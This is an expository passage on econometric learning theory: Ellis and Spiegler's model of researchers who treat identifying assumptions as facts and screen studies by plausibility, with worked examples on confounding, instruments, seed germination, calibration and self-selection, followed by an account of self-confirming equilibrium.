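The class-size studies discussed earlier report a gap of s = β + θc + ε. If θ is 0.5 in every study, the true effect β is 5 points and c is 10 points, the average gap is 10. Two strict Bayesians have no strong prior views about β. The first thinks c could be anything from 0 to 20. With unlimited data, she learns that β + 0.5c = 10 and considers every effect between 0 and 10 equally likely. The second thinks confounding could work in either direction, with c anywhere from −20 to 20, and ends up with a range from 0 to 20. A researcher who assumes θ = 0 and accepts these studies becomes certain that the effect is 10.

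Both Bayesians still consider the true effect possible, while the researcher has ruled it out. But the Bayesians' best estimates are 5 and 10, and further studies at θ = 0.5 will never make them equal. If both had assumed θ = 0, they would have agreed on 10. Ellis and Spiegler's first reason for the rule is that it produces this kind of consensus.

Their second reason is that strict Bayesian learning is hard to do and communicate. A real study may have several sources of interference, and researchers may not know the size or even the direction of each. A strict Bayesian has to update her beliefs jointly about the effect and all of these sources, then explain the result to colleagues who have to do the same.

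These reasons explain why a community might want identifying assumptions but don't show that it should forget its doubts completely. Ellis and Spiegler concede that their rule is extreme. A more realistic researcher would give the assumption too much weight without ruling out the alternatives. They defend the simplification partly because it makes the model easier to work with and partly because people do adopt working hypotheses and later treat them as facts.

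The researcher assumes that θ is 0 but does not believe it, because she has just seen its value. An ordinary learner with a misspecified model, by contrast, believes the model and expects her estimate to stay the same on average. Suppose the researcher currently puts the effect at 5 points and c at about 10. She expects a study with θ = 0.5 to report a gap of 10, and she knows that she will treat the additional 5 points as evidence about class size. She can therefore predict that her estimate will rise. If someone told her the exact value of c, she could subtract the confounding and would no longer need the assumption.

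A Bayesian with studies at several values of θ could also work out β and c separately. Ellis and Spiegler rule this out by requiring each study to identify the effect on its own, a requirement they say matches the research practice they know.

### The long-run estimate

In the class-size equation, the confounding simply adds to the reported effect. Ellis and Spiegler also model the confounder explicitly. Let x be the supposed cause, y the outcome and u a confounder that nobody observes:

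x = θcu + e₁

y = βx + du + e₂

The confounder has a standard normal distribution, and e₁ and e₂ are independent normal noise. The researcher knows d, the confounder's effect on the outcome, but not β or c. The noise variances are chosen so that x and y each have variance 1, which means e₁ has variance 1 − θ²c².

From the first equation, the covariance of x and u is θc. The covariance of x and y is therefore

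Cov(x, y) = β Var(x) + d Cov(u, x) = β + θcd.

Because both variables have a variance of 1, this is also their correlation. Ellis and Spiegler include an additional term, θ²c²β, which would be correct only if e₁ had a variance of 1, so the formula here is a new derivation.

If θ were 0, the correlation would be exactly β. The researcher therefore treats the correlation in every study she uses as if it came from β alone. To find her long-run estimate, let r be the average correlation in those studies. For a hypothesis that β equals b, the average log likelihood of an observed pair (x, y) is, apart from a constant,

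−½ ln(1 − b²) − (1 − br)/(1 − b²).

Its derivative with respect to b is (r − b)(1 + b²)/(1 − b²)², which is positive when b is below r and negative when b is above it. The best-fitting value is therefore b = r, and by Berk's theorem her belief concentrates there. Averaging β + θcd over the studies she uses gives

long-run estimate = β + cd × E[θ | θ ≤ θ̄].

Let β = 0.1, c = 0.6 and d = 0.5, and suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average θ among the studies she uses is then θ̄/2, so the bias is 0.3 × θ̄/2, or 0.15θ̄.

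| Plausibility threshold θ̄ | Share of studies used | Average θ in those studies | Long-run estimate assuming θ = 0 | Long-run estimate if she knew c and corrected for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.1 |

In the last column, she subtracts 0.3θ from the correlation in each study and finds the true effect at every threshold, so selecting studies by their θ does not by itself cause bias. The bias comes from the false assumption that θ = 0, and the selection determines its size. Here it falls from 0.15 with every study to 0.015 with the strictest threshold.

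This selection reduces the bias because confounding raises the correlation in every study, and raises it more when θ is high. Other kinds of selection could make the bias worse. Suppose c were 0.6 in half of the studies and −0.6 in the other half. A researcher who used all of them and assumed no confounding would get the correct value, 0.1, because the errors would cancel. If she then became suspicious of high correlations and rejected the studies with θ above 0.5 in which confounding inflates the effect, her estimate would fall to 0.025. The researcher in the model can't select studies this way, because she judges a study only by its θ.

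With a stricter threshold, she also takes longer to become certain of a wrong estimate. Suppose each study she uses contributes one pair (x, y). After n pairs, the standard deviation of her belief is approximately (1 − b²)/√(n(1 + b²)), where b is her long-run estimate. With 10,000 opportunities and no screening, this is about 0.009, and the true effect is more than 16 standard deviations from her estimate. With θ̄ = 0.1, she has used only about 1,000 studies and her standard deviation is 0.031, so the true effect is still well within the range she considers plausible. But after a million opportunities at this threshold, her standard deviation falls to 0.003, and the true effect is nearly five standard deviations from her estimate.

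### Why the standard never tightens

The bias would disappear if the threshold gradually fell to zero. To see why it does not, consider how the researcher computes the divergence. The joint density of the three variables is

p(u) × p(x | u, c, θ) × p(y | x, u, β).

The first factor does not involve θ. Neither does the third, because the context gives no further information about the outcome once we know the cause and the confounder. Both therefore cancel when she compares the actual context with θ = 0, leaving only the relationship between x and u, which depends on θ and on what she believes about c.

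Her belief about c never changes, because whenever she uses a study, she updates as if θ were 0, which makes the term θcu zero whatever the value of c. She therefore judges a study with a given θ the same way after a million studies as she did at the start. She needs to assume θ is 0 to learn about β, but the assumption also prevents her from learning how strong the confounding is, and therefore how much error the assumption causes.

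The size of the threshold is easiest to calculate if her belief about c is concentrated closely around 0.6. The correlation between x and u is then about 0.6θ, where the assumption says it is zero. For normal variables, the divergence is

−½ ln(1 − θ²c²).

At θ = 0.5 this is 0.047, so a tolerance of K = 0.047 gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table. A threshold of 0.1 requires K = 0.0018, and a researcher with K above 0.223 accepts every study. If she could learn that c was 0.9, the same tolerance of 0.047 would lower her threshold from 0.5 to 0.33.

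The formula does not contain d, even though the bias is proportional to d. If the confounder had no effect on the outcome, the studies would be unbiased, but a researcher with K = 0.047 would still reject half of them. If d were larger, she would accept the same studies and end up with a larger bias. Her tolerance limits how strongly the confounder may be related to the cause, which is only part of what she would need to know to limit the error in β.

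Her uncertainty about c can also make her more lenient. Suppose she knows that the confounding has strength 0.6 but thinks it equally likely to be positive or negative. At θ = 0.5, the divergence is then only about 0.004, because x and u are uncorrelated on average over the two possibilities. With K = 0.047, she would accept studies with θ well above 0.5. If c is positive, all of those studies exaggerate the effect.

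The result would also differ if she compared only the variables she can observe. If she believes β is 0.1, she should expect a correlation of 0.25 between x and y in the study at θ = 0.5, instead of 0.1. The divergence between these two distributions is about 0.012, compared with 0.047 when she includes the confounder. This divergence would also depend on her belief about β, so her threshold would change as she learned.

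### When the threshold is constant

Ellis and Spiegler's Proposition 3 gives a general condition under which the researcher's standard stays the same. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow to each observed variable from everything that directly affects it. In the confounded case, arrows run from θ, c and u to x, and from x, u and β to y.

An "active parameter" is a fixed quantity that would still affect the observed data if θ were 0. Here β is active and c is not. The condition, called separability, applies to every observed variable that depends on θ even when all the other variables, including the unobserved ones, are known. Each such observed variable must be independent of the active parameters. If this condition holds, the researcher accepts the same set of contexts forever.

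In the confounded case, x depends on θ but is independent of β. The outcome y depends on β, but not on θ once we know x and u, so the condition holds. It fails for the class-size equation s = β + θc + ε, because the only observed variable depends on both θ and β. There the researcher's threshold does change, falling as she becomes more certain of the effect.

The proposition depends only on which arrows are in the graph, so it does not require normal distributions or linear equations. The proof covers a family of divergences that includes the KL divergence.

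Ellis and Spiegler overlook a small problem in applying it to the worked example. To keep the variance of y at 1, the variance of e₂ has to be 1 − β² − d² − 2βθcd, which depends on θ. This adds an arrow from θ to y, so the third factor does not cancel completely and the threshold can move slightly as the researcher learns about β. If she believes that β is 0.25, for example, the divergence at θ = 1 is about 0.237 instead of 0.223. The problem goes away if e₂ has the same variance in every study. The variance of y then changes a little from study to study, but the long-run estimate for any given θ̄ is unchanged, because the slope of y on x is still β + θcd.

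### Instrumental variables

An economist who suspects confounding would often look for an instrument, a variable that affects the cause but is related to the outcome only through it. In the Israeli research on class size, the instrument was the class size that the 40-pupil limit implied for each year group. Ellis and Spiegler show that their analysis also applies to this method. Let z be the instrument:

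z = θcu + e₀

x = πz + κu + e₁

y = βx + du + e₂

The confounder now affects the cause directly, with strength κ, in every study. The context θ determines how strongly the confounder affects the instrument. The researcher knows none of the five quantities c, π, κ, β and d, and the three correlations among z, x and y are not enough to determine β. But if θ = 0, the covariance of z and y is βπ and the covariance of z and x is π. Dividing the first by the second, which is the standard instrumental-variable estimate, gives β.

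When θ is not 0, the covariance of z and u is θc. The covariance of z and x becomes π + κθc, and that of z and y becomes β(π + κθc) + θcd. After averaging over the studies she uses, the researcher's long-run estimate is

β + cd × E[θ | θ ≤ θ̄] / (π + κc × E[θ | θ ≤ θ̄]).

The numerator of the second term is the bias from the earlier case. The denominator measures how strongly the instrument is related to the cause. It is usually well below 1, so dividing by it makes the bias larger. The next table uses the same β, c and d as before, with π = 0.2 and κ = 0.5. It also gives the estimate of a researcher who ignores the instrument and takes the correlation between x and y in the same studies as the effect.

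| Plausibility threshold θ̄ | Long-run estimate with the instrument | Long-run estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 0.373 | 0.365 |
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.353 |

The true effect is 0.1. With a strict threshold, the instrument removes most of the bias. With θ̄ = 0.5, it is slightly worse than the simple correlation, and with no screening it is much worse. A stronger instrument, with π = 0.5, would reduce the bias at θ̄ = 0.5 from 0.27 to 0.13.

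Stevenson and Fischman find that researchers' behaviour can also badly bias instrumental variable estimates. Under assumptions about this behaviour that they consider plausible, the bias remains large even when the first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 200.

Here too, the researcher's standard for the instrument's quality stays the same however much experience she has with it. The active parameters are π, κ, β and d, because these would still affect the data if θ were 0. Only the instrument depends directly on θ, and it is independent of all four. To compute the divergence, she again needs only θ and her belief about c, which she never revises.

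### Certainty in a wrong answer

The econometrician Charles Manski has long criticized empirical researchers for relying on strong identifying assumptions, which he attributes to the "lure of incredible certitude". Ellis and Spiegler describe their model as a tentative account of this behaviour. They say a model exhibits incredible certitude if, for almost all possible true values of the fixed quantities, every stable belief gives probability one to a wrong answer. Here "almost all" means that the exceptions have a total volume of zero, like the points on a line within a square.

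Their Proposition 5 states that this outcome is typical under certain conditions. The context θ runs from 0 to 1, the identifying assumption is θ = 0, and the functions in the model are smooth. The model must also be "regular", which means that it meets three requirements:

- At least one fixed quantity has no effect on the data under the assumption, as is true of c.
- The divergence that the researcher uses to judge plausibility increases with θ, whatever she believes about the fixed quantities.
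- Under the assumption, the distribution of the data responds to at least one of the quantities she wants to learn.

The divergence of the actual data from her predictions must also be a strictly convex function of the active parameters. Its graph is then shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so two different answers can't both fit best. This divergence determines where her belief ends up. It is different from the one in step 2, which she uses to decide whether to accept a study.

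The proposition has two parts. First, every stable belief is certain about the answer to the researcher's question, because the bowl shape means that in the long run she rules out everything except the best fit. Second, models with incredible certitude are dense among the regular models, so if a regular model leads her to the truth, an arbitrarily small change can make it lead her to a wrong answer for almost all true values.

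The researcher attributes everything in the data to the active parameters, including the effects of the quantities she disregards. She gets the right answer only if these effects happen to cancel on average over the contexts she accepts. Ellis and Spiegler write this requirement as an equation, then change the model slightly by adjusting K and adding a small term through which θ and a disregarded quantity affect the data. For almost every such change, the equation fails for almost all true values.

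In the confounded case, if d is not zero, the bias cd × E[θ | θ ≤ θ̄] is zero only when c is exactly zero. A researcher with a continuous prior for c gives that value a probability of zero, so she could work out before seeing any data that she will almost surely become certain of a wrong effect.

The proposition does not establish how large her error will be. With a true effect of 0.1, final estimates of 0.115 and 0.25 both count as incredible certitude, although the first would be good enough for many purposes. The proposition also does not establish that a stable belief exists in every regular model. One does exist in the confounded case, and the researcher's belief converges to it with probability one.

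## When beliefs decide which data are used

In the confounded case, the researcher's threshold depends only on her belief about c, which never changes. If a study instead reports a single result that depends on both the effect and the contamination, her threshold also depends on what she believes about the effect. Her current estimate then affects which data go into her next one. This can make her stricter with experience, or lead her to one of two wrong answers, depending on how her first studies turn out.

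### Why confidence makes her stricter

Ellis and Spiegler call their simplest case a contaminated experiment. It uses the equation from the altruism example,

s = β + θc + ε,

where ε is normal noise with a variance of 1. The researcher's belief about β is normal with variance v, and her belief about c is normal with mean m and variance w. Before she sees the result of a study, she expects it to have a variance of 1 + v + θ²w, and she expects contamination to shift its mean by θm. If θ were 0, the variance would be 1 + v and there would be no shift. The KL divergence between these two predictions is

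D = ½[θ²(w + m²)/(1 + v) − ln(1 + θ²w/(1 + v))].

The formula includes her uncertainty about β but not her best guess. Each study she uses reduces v, which raises D for any given θ, so her threshold falls.

Suppose v and w both start at 1 and m is 0. At first the learner knows so little about β that she already expects results to vary widely. Full contamination (θ = 1) would raise the variance she expects from 2 to 3, a divergence of 0.047. Once she is certain of β, the same contamination would raise it from 1 to 2, a divergence of 0.153. With a tolerance of K = 0.05, she accepts such a study at the start and rejects it later.

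| Studies used so far | Variance of her belief about β | Plausibility threshold θ̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.72 |

The threshold tightens mostly in the first few studies, then stops. The formula contains θ and v only in the ratio θ²/(1 + v), so the threshold is proportional to √(1 + v) whenever it is below 1. Even if she were certain of β, each result would still be noisy, so she would always tolerate contamination that is small enough.

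Her long-run estimate is therefore still biased. It equals β + c × E[θ | θ ≤ θ̄], with θ̄ at its final value. The more contaminated studies she accepted early on don't affect this result, because their share of her data shrinks toward zero. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average θ among the studies she uses is 0.36. With β = 0.2 and c = 1, she becomes certain that the effect is about 0.56.

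Making her tolerance ten times as strict (K = 0.005) lowers the final threshold to 0.38 and the estimate to 0.39, which removes only about half of the bias. Because she expects c to be zero on average, contamination changes only the spread of the results she predicts, not their mean. For small θ, the divergence is then roughly proportional to θ⁴, so she has to divide K by about 16 to halve her threshold. If she expected c to be positive, contamination would also shift the mean, and for small θ she would only have to divide K by about four.

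Ellis and Spiegler's formula implies that the bias shrinks as the researcher's uncertainty about c grows, although they write the opposite. A larger w raises the divergence and makes her stricter. With w = 4 instead of 1 and the true c still at 1, her final threshold is 0.36 and her estimate is 0.38. If c were also twice as large, as the wider prior would suggest, the bias would be 0.36, as before.

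The researcher can also become stricter about her assumptions in more elaborate designs. In the original version of their paper, Ellis and Spiegler consider "front-door" identification, which estimates the effect of x on y through an intermediate variable. This method assumes that the confounder does not directly affect the intermediate variable. That variable depends on θ and on the effect of x, which the researcher is trying to learn. Her initial uncertainty about this effect makes the confounder's influence harder to distinguish. As she learns, she becomes less willing to ignore that influence.

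### Why standards cannot keep loosening

When results are yes or no, her threshold can rise as well as fall. Suppose a botanist wants to know the germination rate β of a new variety of seed. She sows one seed in each trial, but there is a known probability θ that the supplier has sent an old seed, which germinates at an unknown rate c. The probability of success is

P(s = 1) = (1 − θ)β + θc.

She assumes that θ = 0 in every trial she uses, so she learns nothing about c, which she expects to be 1/2. If her current estimate of β is b, she expects a seed to germinate with probability q = (1 − θ)b + θ/2. The divergence that decides whether she uses the trial is

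D = q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − b)].

This is zero at b = 1/2, where she expects old and new seeds to germinate equally often. It increases as b moves away from 1/2 in either direction, so her threshold falls.

Suppose she started with a uniform prior and has seen six successes and two failures, so her estimate is 0.7. With K = 0.01, her threshold, the highest θ at which she will accept a trial, is 0.33. If the next seed germinates, her estimate rises to 0.73 and her threshold falls to 0.28. If it fails, her estimate falls to 0.64 and her threshold rises to 0.50.

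She can't be sure in advance that the threshold will rise. A trial at the current threshold has θ = 0.33 and a divergence of 0.01. The divergence of such a trial would rise to 0.0135 after a success and fall to 0.0043 after a failure. She gives success a probability of 0.7 and failure 0.3, so the average divergence is 0.0107, slightly above the current 0.01.

The same argument works in general. Her predictions after the next study, averaged over the results she considers possible, equal her predictions now. Because KL divergence is convex, the average of the later divergences is at least as large as the current one. So if one result would bring a borderline study's divergence below K, some other result must push it above K.

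Ellis and Spiegler's Proposition 2 applies this to any model in which the divergence never decreases as θ moves away from its assumed value. If the next result has a positive probability of making the researcher accept contexts she now rejects, it also has a positive probability of making her reject contexts she now accepts. Tightening can occur without any chance of loosening, and in the contaminated experiment with normal noise it is certain.

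Proposition 1 covers models without that condition on the divergence and concerns the longer run. Suppose one surprising result persuades the researcher to accept a context she used to reject. Before that result, some series of possible results would have kept her rejecting it indefinitely. If that series now follows, the surprising result counts for less and less, and she eventually rejects the context again. So whenever a result leads her to accept a context she used to reject, there is some chance that the change is temporary.

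Neither proposition gives the size of that chance. The averages in the proof use the probabilities she assigns to results while assuming θ = 0, and the real probabilities may be quite different. She can therefore be very likely to loosen her standard for a long time, as long as this is never certain.

### Two stable beliefs

Suppose that 90% of the new seeds germinate and only 10% of the old ones, while the botanist still expects c to be 1/2. As before, K is 0.01 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she accepts trials up to θ̄, the average θ among them is θ̄/2, and the share of seeds that germinate is

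0.9 − 0.8 × θ̄/2 = 0.9 − 0.4θ̄.

Her estimate moves towards this share as she adds trials. But the estimate also determines θ̄, so the share itself changes as she learns.

| Current estimate | Threshold θ̄ | Success rate in the trials she accepts | Estimate then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | stays |
| 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.55 | falls |
| 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.59 | balances |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.77 | rises |
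| 0.835 | 0.16 | 0.835 | stays |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.86 | falls |

There are two stable beliefs, 0.5 and about 0.835. Neither is correct, but 0.835 is much closer to the true rate of 0.9.

A botanist who believes that β is 0.5 expects an old seed to do just as well as a new one. She therefore thinks contamination changes nothing, and she accepts every trial, however likely it is to contain an old seed. On average, half of the seeds in these trials are old, so the overall germination rate is 0.5, halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, which matches her belief. If her estimate drifts a little, it returns to 0.5, because she keeps accepting every trial as long as the estimate stays between 0.43 and 0.57.

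When her estimate is 0.835, by contrast, she expects old seeds to make a noticeable difference. She rejects any trial in which the chance of an old seed is above 0.16. The remaining trials have a high success rate, which keeps her estimate high.

The tipping point is near 0.59. Just above it, she is strict enough that the success rate in the accepted trials exceeds her estimate, so the estimate rises and she becomes stricter. Just below it, the reverse happens, and she loosens until she accepts everything. Loosening can therefore continue for a long time without contradicting Proposition 2. A botanist who has run many trials and has an estimate of 0.58 will very probably keep loosening, although a long run of successes could still reverse this.

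Chance matters most at the beginning, when a single seed can move her estimate a long way. If she starts with a uniform prior and her first seed germinates, her estimate jumps to 2/3, which is above the tipping point. After a thousand trials, one more seed moves it by at most 0.001. Two botanists with the same prior and the same supplier can therefore settle on different estimates of the germination rate because their first few seeds had different results. Ellis and Spiegler prove in Proposition 6 that this can happen for a range of true values when K is small. One stable belief is then near the truth, and the other is halfway between β and c.

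With a stricter tolerance of K = 0.001, the better of the two stable beliefs improves to about 0.885 and the tipping point drops to about 0.52, but the bad belief, 0.5, remains stable because the divergence at that estimate is zero for every trial. A laxer tolerance of K = 0.05 removes the better belief, so the botanist always ends up at 0.5.

The trap arises, however, only if the success rate across all trials is close to 1/2, the one value at which she sees no harm in contamination. With β = 0.9, this requires c to be below about 0.24 when K = 0.01, and between about 0.06 and 0.14 when K = 0.001. A stricter researcher is therefore less likely to face the trap, but it is just as bad when she does.

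The trap also depends on her being wrong about c. Suppose that half of the old seeds germinate, as she expects. If she begins with an estimate of 0.5, she again accepts every trial, but now 70% of the seeds germinate. Her estimate rises, she starts rejecting the worst trials, and her estimate settles at about 0.87 regardless of where it started. More generally, a botanist who correctly believes that c = 1/2 can keep accepting every trial only if β is also fairly close to 1/2. If she does keep accepting every trial and K = 0.01, her error is at most 0.07.

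In the original example, the botanist who is stuck at 0.5 has the information to discover her mistake. About 86% of the seeds germinate in trials with θ below 0.1, and about 14% in trials with θ above 0.9. But she updates on each trial as though θ were 0, so she never compares the two groups. Ellis and Spiegler contrast their researcher with learners in other economic models who test a model before deciding whether to adopt it. Their researcher consults only her current belief, which in this example keeps her from seeing the mistake.

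### The condition for a stable belief

Proposition 4 gives a general test that every stable belief has to pass, provided that the set of studies the researcher accepts changes continuously with her belief near that point. Start with a candidate belief. It determines which contexts she accepts, and together with the true values of β and c, these contexts determine the actual distribution of her results. Some hypotheses predict this distribution best under the assumption that θ = 0. The candidate can be stable only if it gives these hypotheses a probability of one. In other words, it must concentrate on the values that minimize

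D(actual results in the accepted studies ‖ results predicted if θ = 0).

For the botanist, the best-fitting germination rate is simply the success rate in the trials she accepts, so the condition becomes

b = β + (c − β) × E[θ | θ ≤ θ̄(b)].

The estimate b appears on both sides of the equation because it determines the threshold. In the confounded case the threshold is constant, so the right-hand side does not depend on b and there is only one solution. The contaminated experiment with normal noise also has only one solution. Its threshold changes over time, but it depends on how certain the learner is about β, not on her estimate of β, and in the long run she always becomes certain.

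The argument for the proposition extends Berk's theorem. If the learner's belief converges, the set of studies she accepts eventually stabilizes too. From then on, her results are almost like independent draws from a fixed distribution, as in Berk's setting.

The condition is circular in the same way as a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the researcher only chooses which results to use. Her choice doesn't change how likely a seed is to germinate in any given trial, whereas a seller who changes her price also changes how much she sells.

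A belief can pass the test without being stable. For example, an estimate of 0.59 solves the botanist's equation, but if her estimate shifts slightly from that value, it keeps moving away. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that her belief converges.

The proposition can fail without continuity. Suppose β is 0.6 and c is 0.9, and trials come in two equally common kinds, with θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. The botanist still expects c to be 1/2, and K is 0.01. If her estimate is below about 0.64, she uses both kinds, and 67.5% of the seeds germinate, which pulls the estimate up. Above 0.64, she uses only the clean trials, where 60% germinate, which pulls it down. Her estimate therefore settles at about 0.64, although this is not the best fit to either set of trials. At that point, a tiny change in her belief adds or removes half of the trials, so the proposition does not apply.

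### Learning the sum but not the parts

So far the researcher has had only one assumption. Ellis and Spiegler also consider cases where she can choose between assumptions. Her current beliefs then influence both whether she uses a result and how she interprets it.

Their first example imitates calibration, a common practice in quantitative macroeconomics. A model of the whole economy often has more unknown quantities than the data can determine, so economists assign values to some of them and use the data to estimate the others. In the simplified version, every result is

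s = β₁ + β₂ + ε,

and the researcher wants to know both β₁ and β₂. Each time, she treats one of them as known, fixing it at her current best estimate, and updates her belief about the other. She chooses the assumption with the smaller KL divergence, which means that she always fixes the quantity she is more certain about. Ellis and Spiegler assume that K is large enough for her to use every result.

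If she starts out equally uncertain about β₁ and β₂, she alternates between updating them. After she updates her belief about β₁, that belief is more precise, so she fixes β₁ and updates β₂. With unlimited data she learns the correct sum of β₁ and β₂ and becomes certain of each. But her individual estimates are wrong with probability one, and how she divides the sum between them depends on the order in which she learned.

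Suppose that β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 3, that her initial estimates are both 0, and that her initial variances are both 1. If each result happened to equal the true sum of 4, the first few updates would be as follows:

| Result | Quantity she updates | Estimate of β₁ | Estimate of β₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | β₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | β₁ | 2.33 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 4 | β₂ | 2.33 | 1.22 | 3.56 |

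Because she updates β₁ first, she credits it with half of the initial gap of 4, which leaves only 2 to explain when she updates β₂. As the process continues, the estimates approach 2.58 and 1.42, as they would for any pair of true values that add up to 4.

Noise in the results adds a lasting random error. In an ordinary average, the influence of any single observation disappears as more arrive, but here the first result permanently shifts her estimates. If it is one unit too high, her final estimate of β₁ is about 0.36 higher and her final estimate of β₂ is about 0.36 lower. The noise in all the results combined gives each final estimate a standard deviation of about 0.67 around the value given earlier, although she is certain of both.

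A strict Bayesian with the same prior would also learn that the sum is 4. She would then estimate β₁ at 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, and more data would not reduce that uncertainty. The calibrating researcher has no better information about the parts, but she no longer accounts for her uncertainty because she has repeatedly treated a guess as a known value.

### When the choice of method reinforces itself

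The other example concerns self-selected samples. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people would earn as musicians, but has incomes only for those who became musicians. If musicians differ from people who didn't enter the profession, their incomes may be a poor guide to what those people would have earned in it.

Let z be 1 for people who live in a large city and 0 for everyone else, and let u be how much a person loves music, which the researcher can't observe. Living in a city and loving music both make people more likely to enter. The context θ is the probability that a person's entry depends on u rather than on unrelated chance. The average income of the musicians in each group is

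β + γz + δθλ,

where β is the basic income she wants to know, γ is the direct effect of living in a city, and δ is the effect of loving music. The known number λ is the average u among musicians whose entry depended on it. It is 0.80 outside cities and 0.29 in them, because people outside cities need a stronger love of music to enter.

This gives her two averages and three unknown quantities, so she needs an assumption. She can assume that entry is random (θ = 0) and treat the data as a natural experiment. Or she can assume that living in a city affects entry but has no direct effect on income (γ = 0), and use the difference between the groups to estimate and remove the effect of selection. James Heckman introduced this kind of correction in 1979. Ellis and Spiegler simplify it by assuming that the researcher already knows how entry works.

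The learner again chooses the assumption with the smaller divergence and skips the study if both divergences exceed K. She assumes random entry when θ is low, and either skips the study or assumes γ = 0 when θ is high. A large K removes the gap between the ranges of θ where she makes each assumption, so she uses every study. She assumes random entry in more studies if she believes γ is far from zero or is very uncertain about it, and in fewer if she believes δ is far from zero.

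Suppose that β is 10 and γ is 1, both in thousands of dollars, and that δ is −2, perhaps because people who love music will accept lower pay. With unlimited data from studies at θ = 0.5, each assumption on its own would give these estimates:

| | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 1 | −2 |
| Assuming random entry | 9.2 | 1.5 | not updated |
| Assuming γ = 0 | 11.6 | not updated | −5.9 |

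Under either assumption, the researcher attributes the effect she has ruled out to the one she is estimating. If she assumes random entry, she overestimates γ, which makes γ = 0 seem less plausible to her. If she assumes γ = 0, she greatly overestimates the size of δ, which makes random entry seem less plausible. The results of whichever method she happens to favour early on therefore give her a reason to keep using it.

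This depends on the true values. If δ were 2 instead of −2, she would estimate γ at only about 0.5 when assuming random entry. The alternative assumption would then be more attractive to her than if she knew the correct value.

A researcher's method can persist even without misattribution because she rarely tests the belief behind it. If she is confident that γ is near zero, she will usually assume that it is exactly zero, and she updates her belief about γ only in the few studies where she assumes random entry. Ellis and Spiegler conclude that such a mistaken belief will take a long time to correct, but they do not prove that it can last forever, as the botanist's belief in a germination rate of 0.5 can.

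## Self-confirming equilibrium and how it differs from fitting a wrong model

The doctor who gave up on a better drug and the botanist who settled on a germination rate of 0.5 are both wrong, and both keep seeing the results they expect. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium if the learner is also making the best choice given her belief. The doctor fits this description, but the botanist fits only part of it, and how much depends on what we count as her data.

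### The definition

In a Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right. In *Self-confirming equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) kept the first requirement but asked only that beliefs be right about what happens when everyone plays as usual. Suppose a baker wants to open a shop in a town that already has a bakery, but stays away because she expects the local baker to start a price war. In fact he would put up with her, but she never finds out as long as she stays away.

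To write this in symbols, let ν be the actual behaviour of the other players and μ a player's belief about it. U(a, μ) is the payoff she expects from action a, and P(m | a, μ) is the probability she gives to observing m after taking that action. Behaviour is a self-confirming equilibrium if, for every player and every action a that she takes with positive probability, some belief μ satisfies two conditions:

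U(a, μ) ≥ U(a′, μ) for every action a′ open to her

P(m | a, μ) = P(m | a, ν) for every possible observation m.

A Nash equilibrium replaces the second condition with μ = ν. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) defines the concept in this general way, where m can be anything a player observes. For Fudenberg and Levine, m is the sequence of moves the players actually make. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea independently in 1987 and called it conjectural equilibrium.

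More of a player's wrong beliefs can survive when she observes less. Formenti notes that self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide if players observe their own payoffs and what they learn about others does not depend on their own actions. The second condition does not hold for the baker, because she would have to open a shop to see how her rival reacts. Formenti also quotes Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1937 that an equilibrium may exist only because "some people have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans.

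Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* introduced a related concept around the same time, for games that the same players play repeatedly. In a subjective equilibrium, each player responds optimally to her beliefs about her opponents' strategies, and these beliefs give the right probabilities for the play that actually occurs. If everyone sees every move, the players behave approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993), also by Kalai and Lehrer, applies the idea to cases that include a single player with a multi-armed bandit, which is the doctor's problem.

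### How it can differ from Nash equilibrium

An outsider could not detect the baker's mistake by watching the two bakers. If her rival did plan a price war, she would be right to stay away and he would never have to fight, which would be a Nash equilibrium with the same visible result. With more than two players, wrong beliefs can support results that no Nash equilibrium produces.

Suppose two business partners earn 1 each while they stay together. If either demands a split, an arbitrator who does not know who demanded it awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. Each partner believes that the arbitrator would favour the other, so neither demands a split and the arbitrator never acts. They can't both be right, because if the arbitrator would favour the first partner with probability p, a split is worth 3p to her and 3(1 − p) to the other partner, and at least one of these amounts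 is 1.5 or more. In a Nash equilibrium both would know p, and one of them would demand a split.

*Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE) by Fudenberg and Levine*, a set of lecture slides, lists two more sources of difference. One is that a player may think her opponents' actions are correlated when they are not. Suppose an exporter can earn 1 at home or sell one of two products abroad, where each of two rivals will either cut prices or advertise. The first product loses 3 if both rivals cut prices and earns 3 otherwise. The second loses 3 if both advertise and earns 3 otherwise. If the rivals act independently, at least one of these losses has a probability of at most 1/4, so the corresponding product earns at least 1.5 on average. But if she thinks the rivals will both do the same thing, and that the two actions are equally likely, she expects to earn nothing on average from either product and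 stays at home.

People in the same role can also hold different beliefs because they have made different choices. One in four of the doctors who tried the new drug went back to the old one, and the rest kept using it. Both groups see the results they expect. A single belief could justify both choices only if it implied that the two drugs were equally good, which is why the definition lets μ depend on a.

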